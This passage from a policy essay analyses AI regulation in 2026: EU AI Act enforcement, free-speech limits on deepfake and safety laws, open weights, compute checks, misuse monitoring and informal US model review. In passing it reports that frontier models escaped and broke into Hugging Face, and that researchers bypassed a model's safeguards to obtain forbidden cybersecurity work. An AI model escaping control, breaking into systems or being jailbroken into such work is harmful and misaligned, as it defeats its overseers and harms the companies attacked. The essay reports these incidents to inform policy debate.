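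National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems. Member states should have appointed these authorities by August 2025, but many missed the deadline, and when enforcement began a year later the Commission was still reminding governments to appoint them properly and give them enough resources. The rules on frontier models avoid this problem because they are enforced centrally. Christoph contrasts this with the GDPR, which privacy authorities in 27 countries have applied unevenly, some of them without the resources to do it well.

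### Why the high-risk rules moved to 2027 and 2028

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, when it was becoming clear that the technical standards would not be ready in time. The new dates are:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

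The Omnibus did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. It also put the AI Office in charge of AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

A reasonable argument for the delay is that an authority that fined companies for missing a standard that does not exist would punish them more or less at random and probably lose in court. But according to the *New York Times* report, fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act down. Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for compliance earlier than they had to, while those that waited saved money, so firms may put off preparing for the next deadline. Because of the postponement, job applicants rejected by biased recruitment software in 2027 will have to rely on the GDPR and older anti-discrimination laws.

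### Early enforcement of the Digital Services Act

The Commission has already enforced a new technology law, the Digital Services Act, against large American companies. It supervises the biggest online platforms directly under that law, and Christoph considers this supervision the closest precedent for the AI Office.

| | Digital Services Act, largest platforms | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
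| Duties began | August 2023 | August 2025 |
| Commission could enforce them | August 2023 | August 2026 |
| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025, €120 million, against X | None |
| Maximum fine | 6% of worldwide turnover | 3%, or €15 million if higher |

The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act about four months after the duties began. If it opens AI Act proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January, that will be four to five months after enforcement began in August 2026, so the AI Office has not been unusually slow. Christoph notes that the early platform cases against X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta led to no fines in the first year, but that companies took the Digital Services Act more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing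 AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened another investigation under that Act in January 2026, into X over sexual images made with its AI tool, Grok.

The comparison with the Digital Services Act is less encouraging once a case is open. The first fine against X came about two years after the first proceedings. On the same timetable, the first fine for an AI developer would come around the end of 2028, several generations of models after the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Platform cases are also easier to prepare, because anybody can open X and see its advertisements and blue ticks, while the important evidence about a frontier model is inside the company. The Digital Services Act also had a larger enforcement staff, with years of experience in competition law.

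Fines will come too late for dangers that develop in weeks, so the Commission would have to rely on emergency measures and binding commitments. It has never had to use either against an AI developer, and nobody knows whether it could gather enough evidence in a few days to keep a popular model off the market.

### A law that failed or one not yet tried

No company has had to obey the high-risk rules yet, so it is too early to call them a failure. The postponement is evidence that the EU set deadlines it could not meet, which is a fault in how it made the law, but it does not show whether the rules would protect anyone.

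The duties for frontier models had applied to OpenAI and Anthropic for almost a year before the July incidents, and both companies had signed the Code of Practice, but their models still escaped. The incidents are evidence that a legal duty alone doesn't make developers careful enough. They are weaker evidence against enforcement, because neither company could be fined at that time.

The Commission's power to demand information has worked at least to the extent that OpenAI and Anthropic have replied. The Commission has not yet tried evaluations, orders or fines. It is too early to call this a failure, but if the AI Office has tested no frontier model by the end of 2027, or accepts incomplete answers without penalty, it will be fair to say that enforcement has failed, whether for lack of staff or will. If a court rules that the testing exemption covers escaped models, the law itself will have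 failed, at least for that danger.

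## What binding rules do to individual freedom

A government that can take an AI model off the market, as the European Commission now can, has some power over what people build, publish and use. But unrestrained AI can also reduce people's freedom. Someone who expects cameras to identify every face at a demonstration may stay at home, and a chatbot that manipulates lonely users weakens their control over their own decisions.

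Individual freedom is at stake on both sides of a lawsuit in Minnesota. In May 2026 the state banned AI tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. xAI sued, claiming that the ban violated free speech, and told the court that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota to avoid fines, according to *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (MPR News, 2026). Some of the users who would lose those features had presumably done nothing wrong. *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. A woman who has seen a colleague targeted with such images may stop posting photographs of herself or speaking in public.

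### The European test for limiting a right

The Charter of Fundamental Rights, the EU's bill of rights, has a general test for such conflicts. Under its Article 52(1), which EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* reproduces with the official explanations, a limit on a right must meet three conditions:

1. **Basis in law.** A law must provide for the limit, so that people can foresee when it applies to them.
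2. **Essence.** The limit must leave the core of the right intact.
3. **Proportionality.** The limit must be necessary and must genuinely serve a public interest that the EU recognises or protect other people's rights. Judges use the three-step test that applies to EU measures in general.

The second condition is unusual because no public benefit can outweigh a breach of it. Lenaerts (2019), in *Limits on Limitations*, argues that judges should therefore check it before they consider proportionality. He was President of the Court of Justice at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. His main example is the 2015 *Schrems* judgment, about a Commission decision that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, where the authorities could get general access to the content of people's communications. The Court found that this access destroyed the essence of the right to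 privacy, so it did not have to weigh privacy against national security.

In *Digital Rights Ireland*, a year earlier, the Court considered a law that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, and when. The law left the essence of privacy intact because the records did not include what people said, but it still failed because it covered practically everybody, including people with no link to any crime. By the same reasoning, a law that gave the police a copy of every chatbot conversation would probably fail the second condition, however many attacks it prevented. A law that let the police use a judge's warrant to obtain one suspect's conversations would probably pass all three.

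Freedom of expression has the same meaning in the Charter as in the European Convention on Human Rights, so the case law of the European Court of Human Rights also counts. The AI Act limits this freedom slightly by requiring providers to mark AI-generated content. A text watermark makes a language model slightly more likely to produce certain words, so that software can recognise the pattern. In an August 2026 Techdirt post, Mike Masnick argues that the duty addresses a threat that never really appeared and falls hardest on people who use AI properly. A student who uses AI to polish an essay in a second language, for instance, could be suspected of cheating. He adds that Anthropic's watermark seems to go further than the law requires, so the company is responsible for part of the burden. The duty would probably survive the Charter test, since people can still publish whatever they like, but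 the case for marking fake videos is stronger than the case for marking ordinary text.

Article 13 of the Charter separately protects scientific research, but a university that publishes its model for anyone to use may lose the AI Act's research exemption. The freedom to conduct a business is the weakest of these rights in practice. Amazon relied on this freedom in its failed challenge to the Digital Services Act, and a developer that objects to the cost of safety tests can expect a similar result.

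### The ban on live facial recognition

One of the AI Act's prohibitions exists mainly to protect freedom. Since February 2025 the police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except where it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- finding missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
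- finding a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

A country that wants to use these exceptions must pass its own law. The police then need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

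A ban on using cameras to identify people in public, with exceptions for cases such as kidnapping, is a fair attempt at proportionality. A total ban would make it harder to find a kidnapped child in a railway station, while a general permission would end anonymity in public. Opponents of the exceptions reply that a city has to install the cameras and software in advance to use them for the rare kidnapping. A later government could then watch everyone just by changing the law or ignoring it.

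The ban also leaves gaps. It covers only law enforcement, so a shopping centre's cameras fall under privacy law instead. The Act does not apply to national security, and border checkpoints do not count as public places. The largest gap is probably that the ban covers only live searches, so officers can film a demonstration and search the recording for faces the next day. The Act requires such later searches to have a link to a crime, and usually an authorisation, but those safeguards are part of the high-risk rules that the EU postponed until December 2027. Until then, protesters must rely on the older law on police data, which allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary.

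### When American law treats AI as speech

Under the US First Amendment, the test depends on how a law affects speech, whereas Article 52(1) sets a single test. If a law singles out speech because of its topic or opinion, judges apply *strict scrutiny*, which requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and has chosen the least restrictive means of serving it. Few laws survive this test. If a law aims at something other than the message and burdens speech only incidentally, judges apply *intermediate scrutiny*. The government then needs only an important interest, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary. A law that doesn't affect speech needs only a reasonable purpose.

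Much therefore depends on whether a model counts as speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, for which American export rules required a licence. An appeals court panel held in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding, and the government relaxed its rules. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny because it targeted what the program did.

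Model weights look more like the DVD program, because people download these billions of numbers for what they can do, not to learn an author's opinions. But a developer can answer that it chose the training data and shaped the model's character, much as an editor shapes a newspaper.

The output is harder to classify. A person who publishes an AI-made video is plainly speaking, but when a chatbot answers a question, the speaker could be the developer, the user or nobody. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. But even words without a speaker may have some protection, because American law also recognises a right to receive information.

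### Approval before release and compelled disclosure

A *prior restraint* is an official order that stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional, because an official who can refuse permission can silence critics without having to prove anything. If models are speech, this doctrine threatens any licensing law, including the MONITOR Act's requirement of government approval before release. For example, an administration that disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could find a safety reason to delay the next version.

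Defenders of licensing would say that an official who measures whether a model can break into a bank isn't judging its opinions. They can also cite a federal judge's 1979 order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, though it is a weak precedent because the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Careful drafting is a better defence. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. A licensing law with those safeguards and a closed list of measurable dangers would be much more likely to survive a court challenge than one that let officials refuse any model they thought unsafe. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are even easier to defend, because they expire and the government must justify them at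 a hearing.

Disclosure laws raise a different free-speech problem because they compel companies to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision about lawyers' advertisements, the government may require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Outside commercial speech, the test is much stricter. A duty to report that a model broke into another company's computers would probably pass the *Zauderer* test easily. The California and New York laws in effect also require developers to publish their views on catastrophic risk, which is easier to challenge because the size of that risk is controversial. Confidential reports to a regulator would weaken the objection, but the public would learn less.

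### The rulings on state deepfake laws

Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of things that never happened. Thirty-one American states have laws against them in elections, according to *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland, 2026). By September 2026, challenges to these laws and to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools had produced the following results.

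| Law | What it restricts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2839 | Deceptive election content likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result | A judge struck it down under the First Amendment in August 2025 |
| Hawaii, Act 191 | Reckless distribution of deceptive election media without a disclaimer | A judge struck it down under the First Amendment in January 2026 |
| Montana, SB 25 | Negative AI-made campaign ads without a disclaimer in the 60 days before an election | A judge found it likely unconstitutional but blocked it only for the people who sued |
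| California, AB 2655 | Platforms that fail to remove or label deceptive election content | A judge struck it down, but because it conflicted with a federal statute |
| Minnesota, election law of 2023 | Deepfakes meant to influence an election | In force; an appeals court found that the challenger had waited too long to seek a temporary block |
| Minnesota, nudification law of 2026 | Tools that make sexual images of real people | In force while xAI's lawsuit continues |

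Federal judges had struck down two state deepfake laws on First Amendment grounds. The Montana ruling is more limited. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports only that the law is likely unconstitutional, and *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that the order covers only the ads of Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee. In California, the judge who ruled against AB 2655 relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, although Reason Foundation's *Free speech rights secure a legal victory over California’s restrictive deepfake laws* presents the outcome as a free-speech victory. The appeals court left Minnesota's election law in place but did not approve it. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in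 Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that a state legislator asked for the temporary block 16 months after the law passed.

The most detailed reasoning is in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls had made a parody campaign ad with an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice. Under California's AB 2839, he could have been liable for it unless he added a disclaimer. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but held that the means it chose violated the First Amendment. He also held that the law was too vague under the Fourteenth Amendment.

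Mendez found that the law discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. The law required only that harm be "reasonably likely", and it let almost anyone who received a video sue over it. On many videos the required disclaimer would have filled the whole screen, which he said would "kill the joke". California could have limited the law to false statements about when and where to vote or to fakes that actually intimidated voters, or it could have relied on fact-checking instead. The state's expert answered that deepfakes spread too fast for a government to correct. The challengers' expert pointed to fact-checking tools already in use on social media, and Mendez thought California hadn't shown that these would fail.

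Judge Shanlyn Park reached a similar conclusion about Hawaii's law, which carried criminal penalties. One of the challengers, Dawn O'Brien, wanted to post AI images of the governor holding a sign that read "Free speech is cancelled". Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the ruling and lists the alternatives Park thought workable, such as a public database of deceptive content and digital literacy lessons.

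### What the rulings mean for safety rules

Judges applied strict scrutiny in these cases because the laws targeted political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. A rule requiring a developer to protect its model's weights from theft, or to test whether its model can attack a power grid, applies regardless of what its model generates about political candidates. The rulings are therefore weak precedents against safety rules aimed at capability or conduct.

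The alternatives that persuaded the judges also work badly against physical harm. Calvert quotes the classic argument for answering speech with speech, which applies "if there be time" to expose a falsehood. Speech can show voters that a video was fake, but it can't stop a computer worm. Powers Gardner and Cleland would have legislators punish narrow kinds of deception and leave the technology alone, since a narrow definition of AI lets a liar switch tools and a broad one covers ordinary photo editing. That is good advice for elections, but it's less useful when the harm is so large that punishing someone afterwards comes too late.

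Safety legislators should still take some warnings from the cases. Even a compelling interest was not enough to save either law, so a state should be able to show that it considered less restrictive means and why they would fail. It should also be cautious about letting anyone sue. A rule that looks like a safety measure can still restrict content. For example, a law that forbids a chatbot to explain how a virus spreads singles out a subject, so judges might well apply strict scrutiny. A law against helping a user make a weapon is closer to ordinary criminal law.

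These rulings left open whether model weights or a chatbot's own output count as speech. People had made the videos and images or planned to share them, so somebody was clearly speaking. Trial judges made most of the rulings, and higher courts may overrule them.

Minnesota's nudification law is a closer test because it regulates what a tool can do. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office told the court that the law prohibits the tools that let nudified images spread. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that xAI called it an "overbroad, content-based ban". On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank let the state keep enforcing the law, with fines of $500,000 per violation. He thought the public interest favoured the state and that xAI had sued too late to claim an emergency. But he called the constitutional questions "complex" and left them for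 later. xAI gave notice of an appeal. The ruling offers supporters of capability rules some encouragement, but they can't yet cite it as a victory.

### Releasing model weights openly

Many developers publish the weights of their models so that anyone can download and run them. Supporters of restrictions point out that a user can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training, and that the developer can't withdraw a released model or see what anyone does with it. If a model can help make a biological weapon, banning its release could prevent a disaster that no later measure would prevent.

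A ban on publishing model weights would considerably reduce individual freedom. Independent researchers need weights to study how models work, and small companies use them to build products without depending on a rival. A doctor or journalist can run an open model on their own computer and keep the conversations private. Under a ban, they would all depend on a few large companies that could refuse them service. In the United States, a ban might also be an unconstitutional restriction on publishing. The EU's AI Act is milder and exempts open models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk.

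A less restrictive rule would require the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed, because that is how a criminal would use it. The developer could then publish the weights unless the model gave people much more help with a listed danger than they could already get from other models and the internet. For hacking, delaying release by a few months might be enough, because software companies could use the model in the meantime to find and fix flaws in their software. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an American government agency, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights rather than restricting their release. That was reasonable for the models of the time. The case for holding back a particular model gets stronger as models improve, and a mistaken release cannot be undone, but the decision depends on tests that are still unreliable.

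### Checking who rents large amounts of computing power

Few people own enough chips to train a frontier model, but anyone with enough money can rent them from a cloud company. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, roughly as banks do. Investigators could then find out who trained a dangerous model, and a government could stop a hostile group or a company under sanctions from training one.

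Identity checks would end customers' anonymity, which matters most to dissidents and to researchers whose governments distrust them. Banks' experience also suggests that companies turn away customers who look troublesome, because refusing them is cheaper than investigating them. Even when a company knows a customer's name, it does not know from the name what the customer is training.

The obvious way to limit the damage is to check only very large customers. The amount of computing that somebody rents is:

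*operations = number of chips × useful operations per second × seconds*

Suppose one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A student who rents eight of them for a week gets about 2 × 10²¹ operations, one five-thousandth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. If cloud companies had to identify only customers who used more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of that threshold, a customer could rent 1,000 chips for about 29 days before being identified. Nearly all individuals would remain anonymous under this rule. The cloud company could keep the records itself and hand them over only under a court order.

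A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting from several companies, but training one model across separate data centres is slow and difficult. A more serious weakness is that removing the safeguards from an open model takes very little computing power, so the check would not detect it. With a high limit, the check seems to bring a modest gain in safety for a modest loss of freedom. Lowering the limit would increase the loss much faster than the gain.

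### Monitoring users for misuse

A developer that monitors how people use its model can spot someone who seeks help with an attack in small, innocent-looking steps, which filters that check one question at a time would miss. The developer can then close the account and, in an emergency, warn the police.

But people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and political doubts. If they think somebody may read this, they will stop asking some perfectly lawful questions. Monitoring also produces many false alarms, because dangerous users are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that a filter catches 90% of those but also flags 0.1% of the innocent ones:

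*dangerous conversations flagged = 100 × 0.9 = 90*

*innocent conversations flagged ≈ 10,000,000 × 0.001 = 10,000*

The company's staff would read about 10,000 flagged private conversations to find 90 dangerous ones. If a second, more careful filter kept 90% of the dangerous conversations and only 1% of the others, staff would read 181, of which 81 were dangerous. The second filter would miss nine dangerous conversations but protect the privacy of almost 10,000 people. That tradeoff is clearly worth it for fraud, but many people would disagree for biological weapons, and a company could reasonably use a looser filter for that danger alone.

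A less restrictive system would therefore search only for a short list of grave dangers, have software screen text before people read it, delete records that raise no suspicion and let users appeal. The legal limits also depend on who orders the monitoring. The Charter and the American Constitution mainly restrain governments, so a company that monitors under its own terms of service faces fewer constitutional limits, although in Europe it must still obey privacy law. If a statute required monitoring, the Charter test would apply in full, and after *Schrems* the state could not give itself general access to what people write.

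Even careful monitoring has no effect on somebody who runs an open model at home. As monitoring becomes stricter, people have more reason to switch to such models. This applies to patients who want privacy as well as criminals who want to avoid detection.

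## Who sets the rules and who can change them

The democratic argument for a statute is that elected lawmakers should settle questions that are partly about values, such as how many innocent conversations a company may read to catch one dangerous user. The European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and voters can look up how their members voted. Courts can annul an EU law or a decision officials make under it, and anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to an authority. When OpenAI rewrites its safety framework, nobody outside the company has a vote or a right of appeal.

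But legislators can't write detailed tests for products that don't exist yet, so they leave many decisions to people whom voters did not elect.

### Decisions that the AI Act hands on

| Decision | Who makes it first | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure whether a high-risk system is accurate or robust | Committees of private standards bodies | The Commission, which can refuse to recognise the standard |
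| How a frontier developer should assess systemic risk | The experts who drafted the Code of Practice, with industry taking part | The Commission, which approves the code |
| How much computing power creates a presumption of systemic risk | The Commission, if it changes the figure in the Act | The European Parliament or the Council, by objecting |
| Whether a high-risk system's remaining risk is acceptable | The provider | National authorities, if they inspect the system |

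The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards organisations, to write the standards. A committee of experts drafts each text, the national organisations vote on it, and the Commission decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that the method is good enough, so most providers will probably follow the standard.

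Many of the experts work for companies, which can afford to send somebody to meetings for years. Consumer groups and trade unions can take part at European level but have no vote. Having no vote hardly matters when a committee chooses a file format for logs, but choosing a measure of discrimination is the kind of moral question that Orwat and colleagues feared engineers would settle. Standards bodies also usually charge for their texts. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that two non-profit groups should get free access to standards on toy safety, because such standards are part of EU law.

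Independent experts led the drafting of the Code of Practice, and about 1,000 companies, academics and civil society groups could comment. Developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Consulting developers makes sense because they know which tests are practical, but Parliament never voted on the Code.

Parliament has more control over the computing threshold. It can block a change if at least 361 of its 720 members vote against it, so an absent member in effect helps the Commission. Elected politicians can stop a bad change if enough of them notice it in time.

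### Acceptable risk and trust

Voters have the least influence over the provider's own judgement that a risk is acceptable. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) reviewed research on trust in institutions and in AI used by the public sector, and concluded that the EU treats AI as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. They consider this view of trust simplistic and think the EU is overselling what the AI Act can do.

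Suppose a welfare office's software wrongly refuses 1% of claims. Its provider might call that acceptable because human clerks make more mistakes, but a claimant could still have good reasons to distrust the office, for example if it never explains a refusal or ignores appeals. People can also trust a system too much, as when they follow a chatbot's bad medical advice because it seems friendly. In a preprint of the article, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2022) warned that people may trust AI more or less than it deserves.

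*Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) reports the objection that the proposed Act left risk assessment to developers, along with a call for more public participation. This criticism is strongest where a public office uses AI on people who can't choose another provider. It is weaker for engineered viruses, because most people want to prevent a pandemic whoever runs the tests, and public participation would not make a test of a model's biological knowledge more accurate.

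### Capture by the largest firms

Regulatory capture happens when an authority comes to serve the companies it is supposed to supervise. It can happen without bribery, for example when officials depend on the companies for information or hope to work for them later.

In May 2026 the White House invited leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that would have set up a voluntary review of new models. The White House withdrew the order hours before the ceremony, after several last-minute phone calls. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the order was already so deferential to the industry that it disclaimed any mandatory authority. Trump signed a voluntary order less than two weeks later.

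Large companies also had an advantage once officials had designed the review, because start-ups that had not seen the framework could not prepare for it. The administration finalised the framework in August without publishing it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies had read it, while officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

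Both events happened without a statute, so avoiding legislation doesn't prevent regulatory capture. Licensing could still make capture worse, because a company that helps write the licensing test can make the test too expensive for smaller rivals. The opposite danger is that an administration escapes the influence of companies but is accountable to nobody.

### How the US administration reviewed models in 2026

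| Date in 2026 | What the administration did | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 May | Announced wider testing of developers' models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Voluntary agreements |
| 2 June | Ordered officials to design a review of frontier models before release | Executive Order 14409, which makes the review voluntary |
| 12 June | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models | Export controls, probably under a 2018 statute |
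| 26 June | Had OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 | A request |
| July | Began to decide which organisations get early access to new models | No published rule |

The testing agreements let officials examine more than the finished product. NIST (2026), the standards institute that includes CAISI, explains that developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that some tests take place in classified settings.

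The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government early access and help it choose trusted partners. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or "preclearance". An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

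Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

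The directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do forbidden cybersecurity work. Anthropic replied that the technique revealed only minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A senior White House official told *Politico* that the administration had turned to export controls only after spending hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

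The government published neither the directive nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used this power to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never against all foreigners. The act also exempts export-control decisions from the usual federal procedure for judicial review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

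Anthropic restored Fable 5 after 19 days. The Atlantic Council reports that the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5. Other developers could learn little from these terms about how to avoid a similar order.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 during the shutdown. At the government's request, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 customers. OpenAI complied but wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

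In CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denies that the administration approves companies' releases. Perhaps no law required OpenAI to wait, but the company had just seen what happened to a competitor that officials considered uncooperative.

CAISI might have provided a more independent check, but it lost some of its distance from the White House. Officials told it to pause public reports on the models it had reviewed, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays an October report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to two White House advisers. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent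 leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### Informal control or a licence

Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. People who dislike licensing may therefore already be subject to a version of it, without the protections a statute would provide.

Critics on both left and right have made this point. Conner, of the progressive Center for American Progress, argues it in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a group friendlier to the technology industry, describes the June order as an involuntary preapproval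 regime in practice. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials who control a company's revenue can extract concessions, including restrictions on speech.

One advantage of informal control is that officials can act within hours, without waiting for Congress to agree on a definition of a dangerous model. Mythos had hacking abilities that worried many experts, and Conner accepts that another administration might legitimately have acted against it too. Informal control also affects only a few companies, while a licensing statute could cover many more and last for decades.

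Regulating AI through private requests from officials is worse for the rule of law than a well-drafted licensing system. Suppose two models get the same score on a hacking test, and officials allow the release of one but block the other because its developer has criticised the president. Under a statute with public criteria, the second developer can show a judge the two scores. If officials made only a private request, the developer may have no rule to cite and no formal decision to appeal.

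American judges sometimes consider whether an official request is coercive. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of objectionable books, with a reminder that it could recommend prosecution. The commission could not ban anything itself, but the Supreme Court held that the practice was an unconstitutional system of informal censorship. An AI company could try the same argument, but it would have to persuade a court that its model is speech, and it might not want to sue the officials who will review its next model.

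A licensing statute gives this protection only if its criteria are narrow. A law that let the Secretary of Commerce refuse to license any model "contrary to the national interest" would give officials the same discretion permanently.

### The dispute over state laws

The administration has also tried to stop the states from making their own AI rules. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order called "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". It ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states.

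An executive order can't repeal a state law. Only a valid federal law can displace, or preempt, a state law, and it must either conflict with the state law or expressly override it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

Congress could preempt the states, but it has repeatedly declined to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In March 2026 the administration tried again, proposing a legislative framework that would override state laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). A House draft in June would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of four leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports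 opposition from House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that paired preemption with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models. The three main bills of December would not override stronger state laws.

Supporters of preemption also make a democratic argument. Developers sell the same model everywhere, so they may follow California's rules in Texas, where nobody voted for California's legislators. Complying with 50 state laws also burdens small firms most. Opponents answer that if Congress removes state laws without replacing them, voters lose the protections they chose.

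A federal rule's effect on state law depends on whether it is a floor or a ceiling. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gave them 72 hours, a federal floor would leave New York's deadline in force, while a ceiling would give every developer 15 days.

The EU's AI Act is close to a ceiling, since member states generally can't add their own restrictions on matters it covers. But they lost that power only when the EU adopted common rules. Preemption is easiest to defend when common rules take the place of local ones. In the US, the December order targeted state laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them.

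### A treaty that binds governments

States can also bind each other by treaty. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. A government that ratifies it must ensure public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, assess the risks to democracy, and give people a way to challenge serious violations. It must also encourage public debate on important questions about AI.

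The convention binds states, not companies. Each government can apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or pursue the same aims by other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments may exempt activities that protect national security.

Enforcement of the convention is weak because governments report to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine anybody. The United States signed under President Biden, but a state doesn't have to carry out the convention until it ratifies it. The convention could give a parliament or court an argument against a government that uses AI to manipulate an election, but it would do little to make a developer secure its model.

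### What opinion polls can settle

Americans mostly want AI to slow down. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults chose "too fast" and 8% "too slowly". Majorities in both parties thought it was too fast. Chance is very unlikely to explain such a large majority. Even with a simple random sample of only 500 people:

*margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 ÷ 500) ≈ 4 percentage points*

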